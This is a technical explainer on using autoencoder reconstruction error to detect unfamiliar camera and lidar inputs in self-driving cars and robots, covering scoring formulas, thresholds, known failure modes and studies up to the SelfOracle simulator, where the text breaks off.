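# Reconstruction error as a novelty signal for vehicle cameras and lidar

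## How reconstruction error scores a camera frame or lidar sweep

Self-driving cars and mobile robots use neural networks to interpret data from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. These networks become less reliable when the vehicle meets something their training data did not cover. Reconstruction error is one way to detect this during a drive. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train the autoencoder on ordinary driving data. On the road, it rebuilds each new camera frame or lidar sweep, and a monitor compares the rebuilt version with the original. The monitor treats a poor match as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

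A vehicle needs this kind of warning because its driving network produces an output for any input. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a steering network trained only on images of highways, which "will still output steering angles" when shown a narrow city street. The vehicle also cannot measure its own accuracy as it drives. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, point out that the usual accuracy measure for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel by what it shows, requires correct labels, which nobody has while the car is moving. Safety guarantees, moreover, apply only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions its designers specify. Because it is hard to tell when a system has left that domain in a complex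 environment, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, include detection methods in the safety argument.

The use of reconstruction error as a novelty signal dates from the early 1990s. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added a second set of outputs to a small steering network so that it reproduced its 30-by-32 input image while steering a test vehicle. Reconstruction is now one of five approaches that Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) identify in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The other four are based on next-frame prediction, generative models, the perception network's confidence scores, and comparisons of extracted features.

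### From frame to code and back

An autoencoder consists of an encoder g and a decoder f. The encoder turns an input x of n numbers into a code h = g(x) of q numbers, and the decoder turns the code into a rebuilt input x′ = f(h), again of n numbers. For a colour image, n is the width times the height times three. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average difference between x and x′ over the training set. The input serves as its own target, so the data needs no labels.

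The code has to be restricted in some way. Michelucci (2022) explains in *An Introduction to Autoencoders* that a network with enough room may learn the identity function, which simply copies the input. Such a network would reproduce unfamiliar images as accurately as familiar ones. The common remedy is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the input. In Michelucci's example of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, sixteen numbers are enough to rebuild the digits legibly, but with only eight, a 4 comes back as a 9. Codes for road images are larger, but the images are still heavily compressed. In Löhdefink and colleagues' design, the encoder halves the width and height four times and ends with eight values per remaining position. This reduces 768 colour values (16 by 16 pixels in three channels) to eight numbers, a ratio of 96 to 1.

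### Squared error and decibels

The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error. For a frame of width W, height H and C colour channels, it is

MSE = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

where the sum runs over every pixel and every channel. The result is a frame score, a single novelty number for the whole image. Squaring gives large misses extra weight: one value that is wrong by 0.5 adds as much as 25 values that are wrong by 0.1. Averaging discards all information about where in the frame the error lies. The formula also works for lidar once the sweep has become a range image, a grid whose cells hold distances in place of colours.

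Some studies convert the error to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure borrowed from image compression and expressed in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

Here "peak" is the largest value a pixel can take. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the rebuilt frame is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. The mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, the ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the PSNR is 20 dB. On the 0 to 255 scale that Löhdefink and colleagues use for this formula, the same frame is wrong by 25.5 everywhere and its mean squared error is about 650, but the PSNR is still 20 dB. This makes PSNR convenient for comparing studies that use different scales. PSNR rises as the error falls, by about 6 dB when the error at every pixel is halved, so a monitor that uses PSNR raises its alarm when the value drops.

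Squared error matches human judgments of likeness only loosely. Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, compares a handwritten 2 with two other images. The same 2 moved half a pixel down and to the right has a squared distance of 0.2693 from the original, while an image that hardly resembles a 2 has a distance of 0.0387. Road scenes are full of fine edges, such as railings and foliage, and misplacing those edges slightly can add more error than losing a smooth, low-contrast object. Pomerleau avoided squared distance for a different reason. The overall brightness and contrast of the input and its reconstruction could differ even on a familiar road, so he defined the error as one minus the correlation between the two images, which ignores such differences.

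### What a variational autoencoder adds

An ordinary autoencoder assigns each input a single code, and the codes can settle into isolated clusters. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that decoding a point from the empty space between clusters gives meaningless output. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, puts a probability model on the latent space, the space of codes. Its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the network draws the code z at random from the distribution they define. A fixed prior distribution p(z), normally a standard Gaussian, describes how codes should be spread before any input arrives. The decoder defines p(x|z), a distribution over images given a code.

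Training maximises the right-hand side of this inequality:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

On the left is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the complete model gives to the image x. On the right, E denotes an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x), and E[log p(x|z)] rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide, so subtracting it keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form, a sum over the numbers in the code, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

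KL = ½ × Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A number in the code with standard deviation 1 adds 0 to this sum if its mean is 0 and 4.5 if its mean is 3.

Squared error enters through the choice of decoder. Suppose that the decoder outputs a value x′ for each pixel and channel and that the true value x follows a Gaussian around it with a fixed standard deviation s. The log-density of one value is then −(x − x′)² / 2s² minus a constant. If the values are independent given the code, their densities multiply and their logarithms add. Over all D = WHC values of the frame,

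log p(x|z) = −(D / 2s²) × MSE − constant

With s fixed, raising this term is the same as lowering the mean squared error. Kingma and Welling describe the term as a negative reconstruction error.

The choice of s sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and closeness to the prior. Take a colour frame of 320 by 160 pixels, which has 153,600 values, and a mean squared error of 0.01. With s = 1 the squared-error part is 768; with s = 0.1 it is 76,800, while the divergence stays the same. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, observe that much applied work leaves s at 1 without comment and then tunes the balance by hand with a weight, β, on the divergence. They add that common software averages the two terms over their dimensions where the theory requires sums, which shifts the balance again. A high β makes the reconstructed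 images lose detail, which raises the error on ordinary frames and narrows the gap between their errors and those of novel frames.

### Three scores that are easy to confuse

A trained VAE can supply at least three different novelty scores, and the literature is not careful with their names.

Reconstruction error is the difference between a frame and its rebuilt version. Computing it takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, and an ordinary autoencoder is enough.

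Likelihood, p(x), is the density that the model assigns to the frame across all possible codes. Computing it means integrating p(x|z) p(z) over the whole latent space, which is intractable for a neural-network decoder. Estimating the integral by sampling codes from the prior works poorly, as Doersch explains, because almost every code contributes almost nothing and the number of samples needed becomes enormous. A monitor can instead estimate the lower bound given above, which combines reconstruction and divergence. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, use "likelihood" for the reconstruction term alone. That usage is defensible, because log p(x|z) is the log-likelihood of the frame given one code, but it is a different quantity from p(x).

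The divergence between code and prior depends only on the means and standard deviations that the encoder outputs, not on the rebuilt image, so a vehicle can leave out the decoder and save computation. But the signal is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues note that designers cannot control which number in the code responds to which kind of novelty.

These scores can disagree about a single frame. If a fallen wardrobe is lying in the street, the encoder might still produce the code for an empty street, which is close to the prior. The decoder would then reconstruct an empty street, so the divergence would be low but the reconstruction error would be high, at least around the wardrobe. The divergence can also be high while the reconstruction error is low, if the code is far from the prior but the decoder still reconstructs the frame accurately.

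### The assumption underneath

Any of these numbers can be computed for any image, but reconstruction error indicates unfamiliarity only if a model trained on ordinary data rebuilds ordinary data well and other data poorly.

Pomerleau reasoned that his network could not encode arbitrary images faithfully because it had few hidden units and learned from a narrow range of situations. It used its limited capacity to encode features that recurred in training, such as road edges and lane markings, and those features could not represent a road with a different number of lanes. The argument is exact for a purely linear autoencoder, whose code captures the directions in which the training images vary most. The reconstruction error is a new image's distance from the space those directions span, so any image inside that space has zero error, however odd it looks. The assumption's weak point is that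 the training objective covers only training images and does not penalize the network for reconstructing novel ones too well.

Using reconstruction error as a safety monitor also assumes that the inputs it flags are the ones the driving network handles badly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) records the main criticism of SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco and Calzana built, which is that its autoencoder has no access to the internal workings of the driving network and shares only a training set with it. Pomerleau's design linked the two more closely, because the same hidden units served both steering and reconstruction. Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably identify driving errors. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best possible detector ranks inputs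 by how much more probable they are under the novel distribution than under the ordinary one. That ratio does not include the loss from a wrong prediction, so the detector may flag an unfamiliar billboard that the driving network handles well and miss a familiar-looking junction where it fails.

### New conditions and new objects

A scene can be "unfamiliar" in two ways. In covariate shift, conditions change but the contents of the scene stay the same, as when a car trained only on daytime images is driven at night or in heavy rain. In semantic shift, the scene contains a category that was missing from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle for a system that has no concept of bicycles. Both shifts can occur together.

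Changed conditions and unknown objects affect a frame's score differently, partly because they cover different amounts of the image. Darkness or fog alters nearly every pixel, whereas an unknown object may occupy a small patch of an otherwise ordinary image. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues similarly ranks shifts of the whole domain as easier to detect than single anomalous objects, and unusual scenes and scenarios as harder still. Changes in conditions may also come from the vehicle itself. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and degrading sensor mounts alongside the weather.

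Some shifts should not trigger an alarm. Feng and colleagues remark that a driving monitor may be required to ignore a move from town to countryside, although the move changes most of the background. Reconstruction error cannot tell such shifts from ones that matter, so designers must make that distinction, mainly by choosing what counts as ordinary training data.

### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

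The monitor raises an alarm when a frame's score exceeds a set threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary frames, or ordinary time windows, that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of novel ones that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Novel data are by definition unavailable in advance, so developers usually have to set the threshold from ordinary driving alone. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the score that ordinary frames exceed only that often. To find it, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution to the ordinary errors, and they mention rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. At 30 frames a second, a car processes 108,000 frames an hour. If the monitor judged each one separately, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 108 false alarms an hour, and one in 10,000 would mean about 11. It therefore matters a lot whether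 a published rate refers to frames or to longer windows.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. As Paplhám and colleagues explain, AUROC equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three ordinary frames have errors of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.010, and two novel frames have errors of 0.008 and 0.012. The novel frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one novel and one ordinary frame, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

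A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare novel frames are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the measure is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other, and on the road ordinary frames far outnumber novel ones. If 100 frames in a million are novel, a monitor that detects 90% of them at a false alarm rate of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

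### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the driver or the system responds in time. If the car has a human driver, the system can prompt them to take over. Otherwise, it has to start an automated recovery that brings the vehicle to a safe state. According to Stocco and Calzana, a missed warning may end in a fatal crash, while a false one causes discomfort and spoils the drive.

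Because the score is continuous, milder responses are also possible. Pomerleau's system drove more slowly as reconstruction became less accurate. It also ran several steering networks in parallel, trained for different kinds of road, and gave control to the one that best reconstructed the current image. If none reconstructed it well, that suggested the vehicle had no suitable network for the road ahead. Hodge and colleagues want developers to write a plan before deployment that specifies the immediate action after an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to correct the underlying problem.

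## The MIT robot's autoencoder and novel objects that are rebuilt too well

A fast-moving robot has to commit to actions that extend beyond the space it has measured. Most practical planners avoid this by considering only actions inside the known part of the map, which slows the robot down. Richter's 2017 MIT doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, replaced that restriction with a learned model of collision probability. One version was a neural network that worked directly from camera images, because a scene's appearance gives clues about the space ahead well beyond the range at which a robot can measure its geometry accurately.

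A collision-prediction network gives an estimate even for unfamiliar images, so Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, paired one with an autoencoder. They argued that the usual ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, such as comparing the outputs of several trained copies, may be inaccurate for inputs very different from the training data. Their robot relied on the collision predictor when the autoencoder rebuilt the current image well, and otherwise reverted to a cautious policy that did not depend on the predictor. In familiar types of environment, the robot travelled 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In novel ones, it also collected images for further training, which expanded the set of familiar environments.

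*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes the robot as a model race car that drove through a hallway. Its monitor was a single autoencoder trained on the predictor's training images. The novelty score was the mean squared reconstruction error, and the threshold was the 99th percentile of the errors on the training set. The false alarm rate of about 1% would be intolerable if each alarm triggered an emergency stop, but here a false alarm only slowed the car somewhat.

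According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy themselves cautioned that the surroundings were highly structured and that a pixel-by-pixel error would not work well on more varied training images. Results on road scenes in Kratz (2019), *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, are consistent with this. Kratz tested three autoencoder-based detectors against unseen weather and unseen landscapes. Two of the three were reliable on simulated road images with little variety, but the results were consistently worse on images from real traffic.

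### A re-test with missing digits

Richter and Roy also trained their autoencoder on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it flagged letters in unusual fonts as novel. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) repeated this test at Clausthal University of Technology in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*. Their network had 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 50 units each, and 784 output pixels. They trained it on 30,000 digits, with the threshold again at the 99th percentile. It accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters.

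Rausch and colleagues suspected that this success depended on how different the letters looked. To check, they removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and used them as novel inputs. The autoencoder still flagged the letters as novel, but it classified 83% of the missing digits as familiar. Although a 3 was a new category for the network, its curves resemble parts of an 8 or a 9, so a code that can represent those digits can probably represent much of a 3.

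An ordinary digit classifier served as the comparison. It counted an image as novel if it gave no known class a probability above 99%, and it flagged 86 of 100 missing digits but only 31 of 100 letters. The autoencoder did roughly the opposite, detecting the large change in appearance but missing the change in meaning.

Changes in meaning can matter more on the road. Rausch and colleagues show two similar images of pedestrians near a zebra crossing, one where the vehicle has to stop and one where it may drive on. A monitor that averages pixel differences is unlikely to distinguish them.

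### Why an autoencoder rebuilds things absent from its training data

A narrow code keeps an autoencoder from simply copying its input, but Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that it can still reconstruct novel inputs accurately. They start with the linear autoencoder, where the reconstruction error is the input's distance from a flat space that the training data determine.

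Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and ordinary inputs lie close to the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can encode an input as the average of its two numbers, h = (x₁ + x₂) / 2, and decode it as (h, h). It encodes the ordinary input (0.9, 0.7) as 0.8 and reconstructs it as (0.8, 0.8), with a mean squared error of 0.01. It encodes (1, −1) as 0 and reconstructs it as (0, 0), with an error of 1, so the monitor would flag that input. The input (100, 100) is much farther from the training data than either, but the autoencoder encodes it as 100 and reconstructs it as (100, 100). Its error is 0, so the monitor would rank it as more ordinary than (0.9, 0.7).

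The general proof follows the same steps. Let the inputs be rows of n numbers, centred so that their mean is zero, and let the code have q numbers. Write V for the n-by-q matrix whose columns are the q directions in which the training data vary most. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix I. A fully trained linear autoencoder has an encoder VC and a decoder C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. The two copies of C cancel, and the rebuilt version of an input x is xVVᵀ. Now choose any row c of q numbers and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Then

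aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cIVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and the reconstruction error is zero. Nothing in the derivation limits the size of c. Starting from the edge of the training data and moving outward along the learned space, one can increase the distance from every training example as far as one likes without adding any error. Bouman and Heskes call this out-of-bounds reconstruction, and they note that an attacker could exploit it deliberately.

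Camera pixels have a maximum value, which limits how far a real frame can be from the training frames. But a frame with many thousands of pixel values can still differ enormously from every training frame while each value stays within its permitted range.

Nonlinear networks can also rebuild novel inputs too well. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative values into zero. For the diagonal data, the simplest such network learns the same weights as the linear one, plus an offset that keeps its hidden unit positive for all training inputs. The unit is also positive for (100, 100), so the network behaves linearly there and rebuilds the point perfectly. A point far enough in the negative direction would make the unit output zero and produce an error, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that every direction has such a limit.

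A novel input can get a low score through this kind of extrapolation or through interpolation between groups of ordinary data. If the training inputs form two clusters around (−5, −5) and (5, 5), the same autoencoder rebuilds (0, 0) without error, although the training set contains nothing near it. A nonlinear decoder can do something similar along a curve. Small changes in its code produce small changes in its output, so the codes between those of two clusters decode to a continuous path of inputs joining the clusters. The autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar input near that path with little error if the encoder assigns it the matching code.

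Bouman and Heskes also trained nonlinear autoencoders on small synthetic data sets, made of one or two clusters or a noisy parabola, and compressed each pair of numbers to a single number. The failures persisted across architectures and types of hidden unit, even though the codes were too narrow for the networks to copy their input. They also review causes proposed by other researchers. One is that ordinary and novel images share low-level features such as edges and textures, so a decoder trained on ordinary images can also reconstruct novel ones. These explanations are compatible, and more than one may apply to the missing digits.

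### Ranges that are too broad or too narrow

Making the autoencoder less capable might prevent these failures, but it has its own drawback. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, September 2026) describes both errors in terms of the network's range, the set of all outputs it can produce. In the ideal case, the network replaces each input with the nearest point in its range, and the reconstruction error is the distance between the two.

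Ordinary data usually fall into several groups. Imagine two groups of three-number inputs, one lying along the first axis and the other along the second. Yamaç and colleagues distinguish three possible ranges. The *meet* contains only what the groups share, here the single point (0, 0, 0). The *union* contains the two lines themselves. The *join* is the smallest flat space that contains both lines, here the entire plane through them. Each range lies inside the next, so the distance from any input to the range can only shrink or stay the same as the range grows:

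| Input | Distance to meet | Distance to union | Distance to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), ordinary | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 0), novel | 4.24 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 2), novel | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the union gives both novel inputs a higher score than the ordinary one. A network whose range has grown to the join rebuilds the novel (3, 3, 0) perfectly. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. A network with too little capacity may keep mostly what the groups have in common, which they call meet preference. It then rebuilds ordinary inputs badly and raises false alarms. In this example, it gives the ordinary (3, 0, 0) a higher score than the novel (0, 0, 2).

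A linear autoencoder cannot learn to rebuild only the points on the two lines. If it rebuilds (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) exactly, it must also rebuild their sum, (3, 3, 0), which is on neither line. A nonlinear network can avoid this, but ordinary training does not penalise it for rebuilding other points, because the training set contains only points on the two lines. The method therefore succeeds when the autoencoder's range covers all the ordinary groups and little else. Minimising the error on ordinary data makes the range cover those groups, but does not stop it from covering much more.

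Yamaç and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the digits 4, 5 and 7 are ordinary. An 8 produces a large error, but a 1 can pass undetected because it can lie within the space that spans the three ordinary digits. Driving data contain many more groups, with different roads, weather and traffic, so the space that spans them all could be much larger.

### Narrower codes

Rausch and colleagues based the width of the code on n, the number of categories the monitored classifier can output. Their first rule sets the width between log₂ n, rounded up, and n. For seven digits, that means between three and seven numbers, and they chose seven. Replacing the 50-unit middle layer with a seven-unit one reduced the misses, but the result was no better than the classifier's on the missing digits.

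Two further rules govern how many layers the network has and how quickly they taper. Within those limits, Rausch and colleagues found by experiment that hidden layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 units worked best. This network failed to flag 8% of the digits left out of training, down from 83%, and raised false alarms on 8% of the known ones. Its code was as wide as in the first attempt, so the additional gain came from the other layers. The search chose the layout using the novelty-detection task itself. Designers of a road vehicle cannot tune a monitor on hazards they have not thought of, so 8% is probably optimistic.

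Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) examined code width more fully in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained each autoencoder on one digit, treated the other nine as novel, and tried ten widths from 2 to 798. The table gives the AUROC for two of the digits. In the "combined" columns, the score adds a distance in latent space to the reconstruction error.

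| Numbers in the code | Digit 0, error alone | Digit 0, combined | Digit 2, error alone | Digit 2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.972 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
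| 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

With reconstruction error alone, novelty detection works best with a code of eight numbers when digit 0 is the ordinary class, and four when it is digit 2. Narrower codes do worse, as do most wider ones, which fits the two opposing failures that Yamaç and colleagues describe. But the best width depends on the data, and finding it required novel digits to test against. Even with a code of only 16 numbers and digit 0 as the ordinary class, Denouden and colleagues found other digits with lower errors than 48% or more of the real zeros. Any threshold that caught those digits would also have rejected about half of the zeros.

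### Distance in latent space

An input far out along the learned space has zero reconstruction error but an unusual code. Denouden and colleagues measure how unusual it is with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a code h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix. For a code with one number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the training codes in the diagonal example have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the input (100, 100) lies 200 standard deviations out, and the monitor can flag it despite the perfect rebuild. Denouden and colleagues divide the distance and the reconstruction error by their respective standard deviations on held-out ordinary images, then add them, so that neither dominates.

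At the code width that was best for reconstruction error on each digit, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for digit 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for digit 8. It barely changed for digit 1, where the error alone already reached 0.999. For digit 5, with only two numbers in the code, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The benefit also disappears for very wide codes (last two rows of the table).

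The method looks less suitable for driving than for single digits, because one mean and one covariance matrix describe a single cluster. If ordinary data form two clusters at codes −5 and 5, a novel input halfway between them has the code 0, which is the mean, and so receives the lowest possible distance. The added term helps with extrapolation but does not detect interpolation. Denouden and colleagues list handling several ordinary classes in one autoencoder as future work, and Bouman and Heskes conclude from experiments that distances and densities in latent space do not always help in practice.

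In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç and colleagues predict that the codes of novel inputs move towards those of ordinary groups as a network approaches the ideal range. Reconstruction error could then become a better novelty signal while latent distance becomes less informative, so a designer could not count on the benefits of the two remedies adding up.

### Training the network to reject disturbances

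Another option is to change the training so that the network has a reason to keep its range small. Yamaç and colleagues add a disturbance to an ordinary input s, which gives a disturbed input s̃, and let the network produce an output ŝ from it. Alongside the usual reconstruction error on undisturbed inputs, the training then minimises

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance and α sets the required margin. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one.

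If the disturbance has size 2 and α = 1, a network that copies the disturbed input produces an output at distance 2 from the clean input and distance 0 from the disturbed one, so its loss is 2 + 2 = 4. A network that restores the clean input has a loss of 0. The older technique of training an autoencoder to remove noise uses only the pulling term.

Yamaç and colleagues report better detection on standard benchmarks and on types of image degradation that were absent from training, but their mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the disturbances sample. Training a network to remove blur and noise teaches it nothing specific about a mattress on the carriageway. The method needs no examples of real anomalies, but its designers must choose disturbances that shift the input in the right directions, which brings back some of the guesswork that novelty detection was meant to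 avoid.

Other researchers store typical patterns from ordinary data in a memory and rebuild every input from those patterns. Bouman and Heskes acknowledge that this can limit out-of-bounds reconstruction but warn that it severely reduces reconstruction quality and makes training much harder.

### Comparing what the driving network uses

Pixels that are irrelevant to the vehicle's decision still count towards the mean squared error. Several researchers have therefore used the monitored network in calculating the score. This also addresses the complaint that an independent autoencoder has no access to that network's workings.

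The final version by Rausch and colleagues passes both the original image and its rebuilt version through the digit classifier and raises an alarm if the resulting categories differ. It flagged all 100 missing digits and all 100 letters, but also 20 of 100 known digits. Even with zero misses in 100 trials, the true miss rate could be about 3%. Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms the less critical error, which is right for a single decision, but an alarm on one in five ordinary frames would make the monitor useless on a continuous drive. The comparison also requires a network that outputs categories, so it doesn't directly apply to a steering network, which outputs an angle.

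Chen and colleagues at Yale had the autoencoder rebuild a saliency map instead of the camera image. The map marks the pixels that contribute most to a steering network's output. They compute it with VisualBackProp, which combines coarse features from the network's deeper layers with finer ones from its earlier layers. On a familiar road, the map shows mainly the road edges and lane markings, and largely omits clouds and shop signs. The autoencoder has hidden layers of 64, 16 and 64 units and rebuilds the map at 60 by 160 pixels.

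They also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two images. For patches x and y it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no correspondence. A blurred rebuild may have the right average brightness, but its pixels do not rise and fall with those of the original, so the covariance and the index are low. In one example, Chen and colleagues altered the same image in two ways that gave almost equal squared errors, 91.7 and 90.6. The index was 0.64 for added noise and 0.98 for increased brightness.

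They trained on the Udacity data set, recorded on roads in Mountain View, California, and used images from a model car on an indoor track as novelties. Held-out Udacity maps had an average SSIM of about 0.7 and the indoor maps almost 0, and the monitor flagged all the indoor test images. Squared error on the raw frames separated the two sets much less clearly. SSIM also separated noisy Udacity images from clean ones, though by a smaller margin, while squared error did not.

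An indoor track differs drastically from a Californian road, so this test provides little evidence about how well the method detects an unfamiliar object on a familiar street. The saliency map may also barely show an unknown obstacle if the steering network does not respond to it. The autoencoder would then have nothing unusual to rebuild, and the vehicle could get no warning when it most needs one.

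In 2020, the same team dropped reconstruction from its next design. In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao trained a second network to predict the steering error directly. Its inputs are the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, and its target is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded steering angles. Training also includes images with small disturbances calculated to mislead the steering network. In one case, a change invisible to the eye moved the steering output from 0 to 26 degrees.

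Autoencoders that rebuilt the raw frames could not tell such images from training data. They also missed a coarser change: an autoencoder trained on Udacity failed to flag the indoor images, which were so plain that it rebuilt them with less error than its own training set. In 2019 the team had counted SSIM's insensitivity to brightness as an advantage, reasoning that convolutional networks tolerate such changes fairly well. It revised that view in the later experiments, where the steering error rose steadily as the images got brighter and the reconstruction-based monitors did not respond.

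Predicting the error comes closer to what a safety monitor needs, but unlike the autoencoder, this method requires recorded steering angles for training. The new detector is itself a neural network and may be wrong on unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues claim that it detects a wider range of novelties than earlier methods, but they don't guarantee that it detects every kind.

### A car that stops for an anomaly

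The Clausthal group has since put a monitor of this family into a full-size car. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues, including Rausch and Zhang, describe a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the objects detected by separate perception networks. When the camera network classified a car poster on a box as a truck and the lidar network detected no vehicle there, the car made an emergency stop. The Anomaly Monitor checks whether camera images resemble the training data. The team names two kinds of method for this check, autoencoders, for which they cite the 2021 digit study, and GANomaly, a detector based on two networks, one that generates images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. They do not specify which method ran in the car, so the test is not evidence for the semantic autoencoder in particular.

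In a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, an actor lay down in the vehicle's path. The training data included pedestrians as a class, but none lying on the ground. The monitor flagged the scene, the car stopped, and the system recorded the data. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

Richter and Roy proposed this cycle for their robot, in which retraining makes novel data familiar. Once the monitor accepts pedestrians who are lying down, the car depends entirely on the perception network to recognise them, including people in other clothes, other positions and worse light. The car-park test was too small to measure this risk. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no detection or false alarm rates. They tested each monitor separately and have not yet validated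 the car's equivalent of the robot's cautious policy, an automatic switch from the neural networks to rule-based object detection with lidar.

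## SelfOracle: predicting crashes of simulated self-driving cars

The tests described so far measure whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images, not whether the vehicle would have come to harm. Stocco and Calzana, with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, built SelfOracle to predict that harm. It uses the reconstruction error of a car's camera images to predict when the car is about to hit something or leave the road. They tested it on simulated drives, where a car can crash hundreds of times without injury or damage.

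### Seventy-two drives

The drives took place in an open-source simulator from the online education company Udacity. Three publicly available steering networks drove the car: DAVE-2 (developed by NVIDIA), Epoch and Chauffeur. Each had learned to imitate a human driver by predicting a steering angle from camera images. The team recorded the 124,638 training images by driving ten laps on each of three tracks (lake, jungle and mountain).

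Each network then drove two laps of each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations (3 networks × 3 tracks × 8 conditions). One condition was the same weather as in the training laps. The other seven were a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day–night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. The simulator logged every collision and every departure from the road, then put the car back on the track.

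The team counted crashes and road departures instead of steering errors because steering errors are hard to define. Nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new scene, and a car can recover from one poor angle but not from many in a row.

### From frame errors to a prediction

SelfOracle can work with any network that reconstructs camera frames, and the team compared five. Four were autoencoders that rebuild the current frame: a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five layers, a convolutional one, and a variational one (VAE). The fifth was a recurrent network (LSTM) that predicts the current frame from the frames before it.

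A single frame can have a high error for harmless reasons, so SelfOracle smooths the errors with a moving average over k frames:

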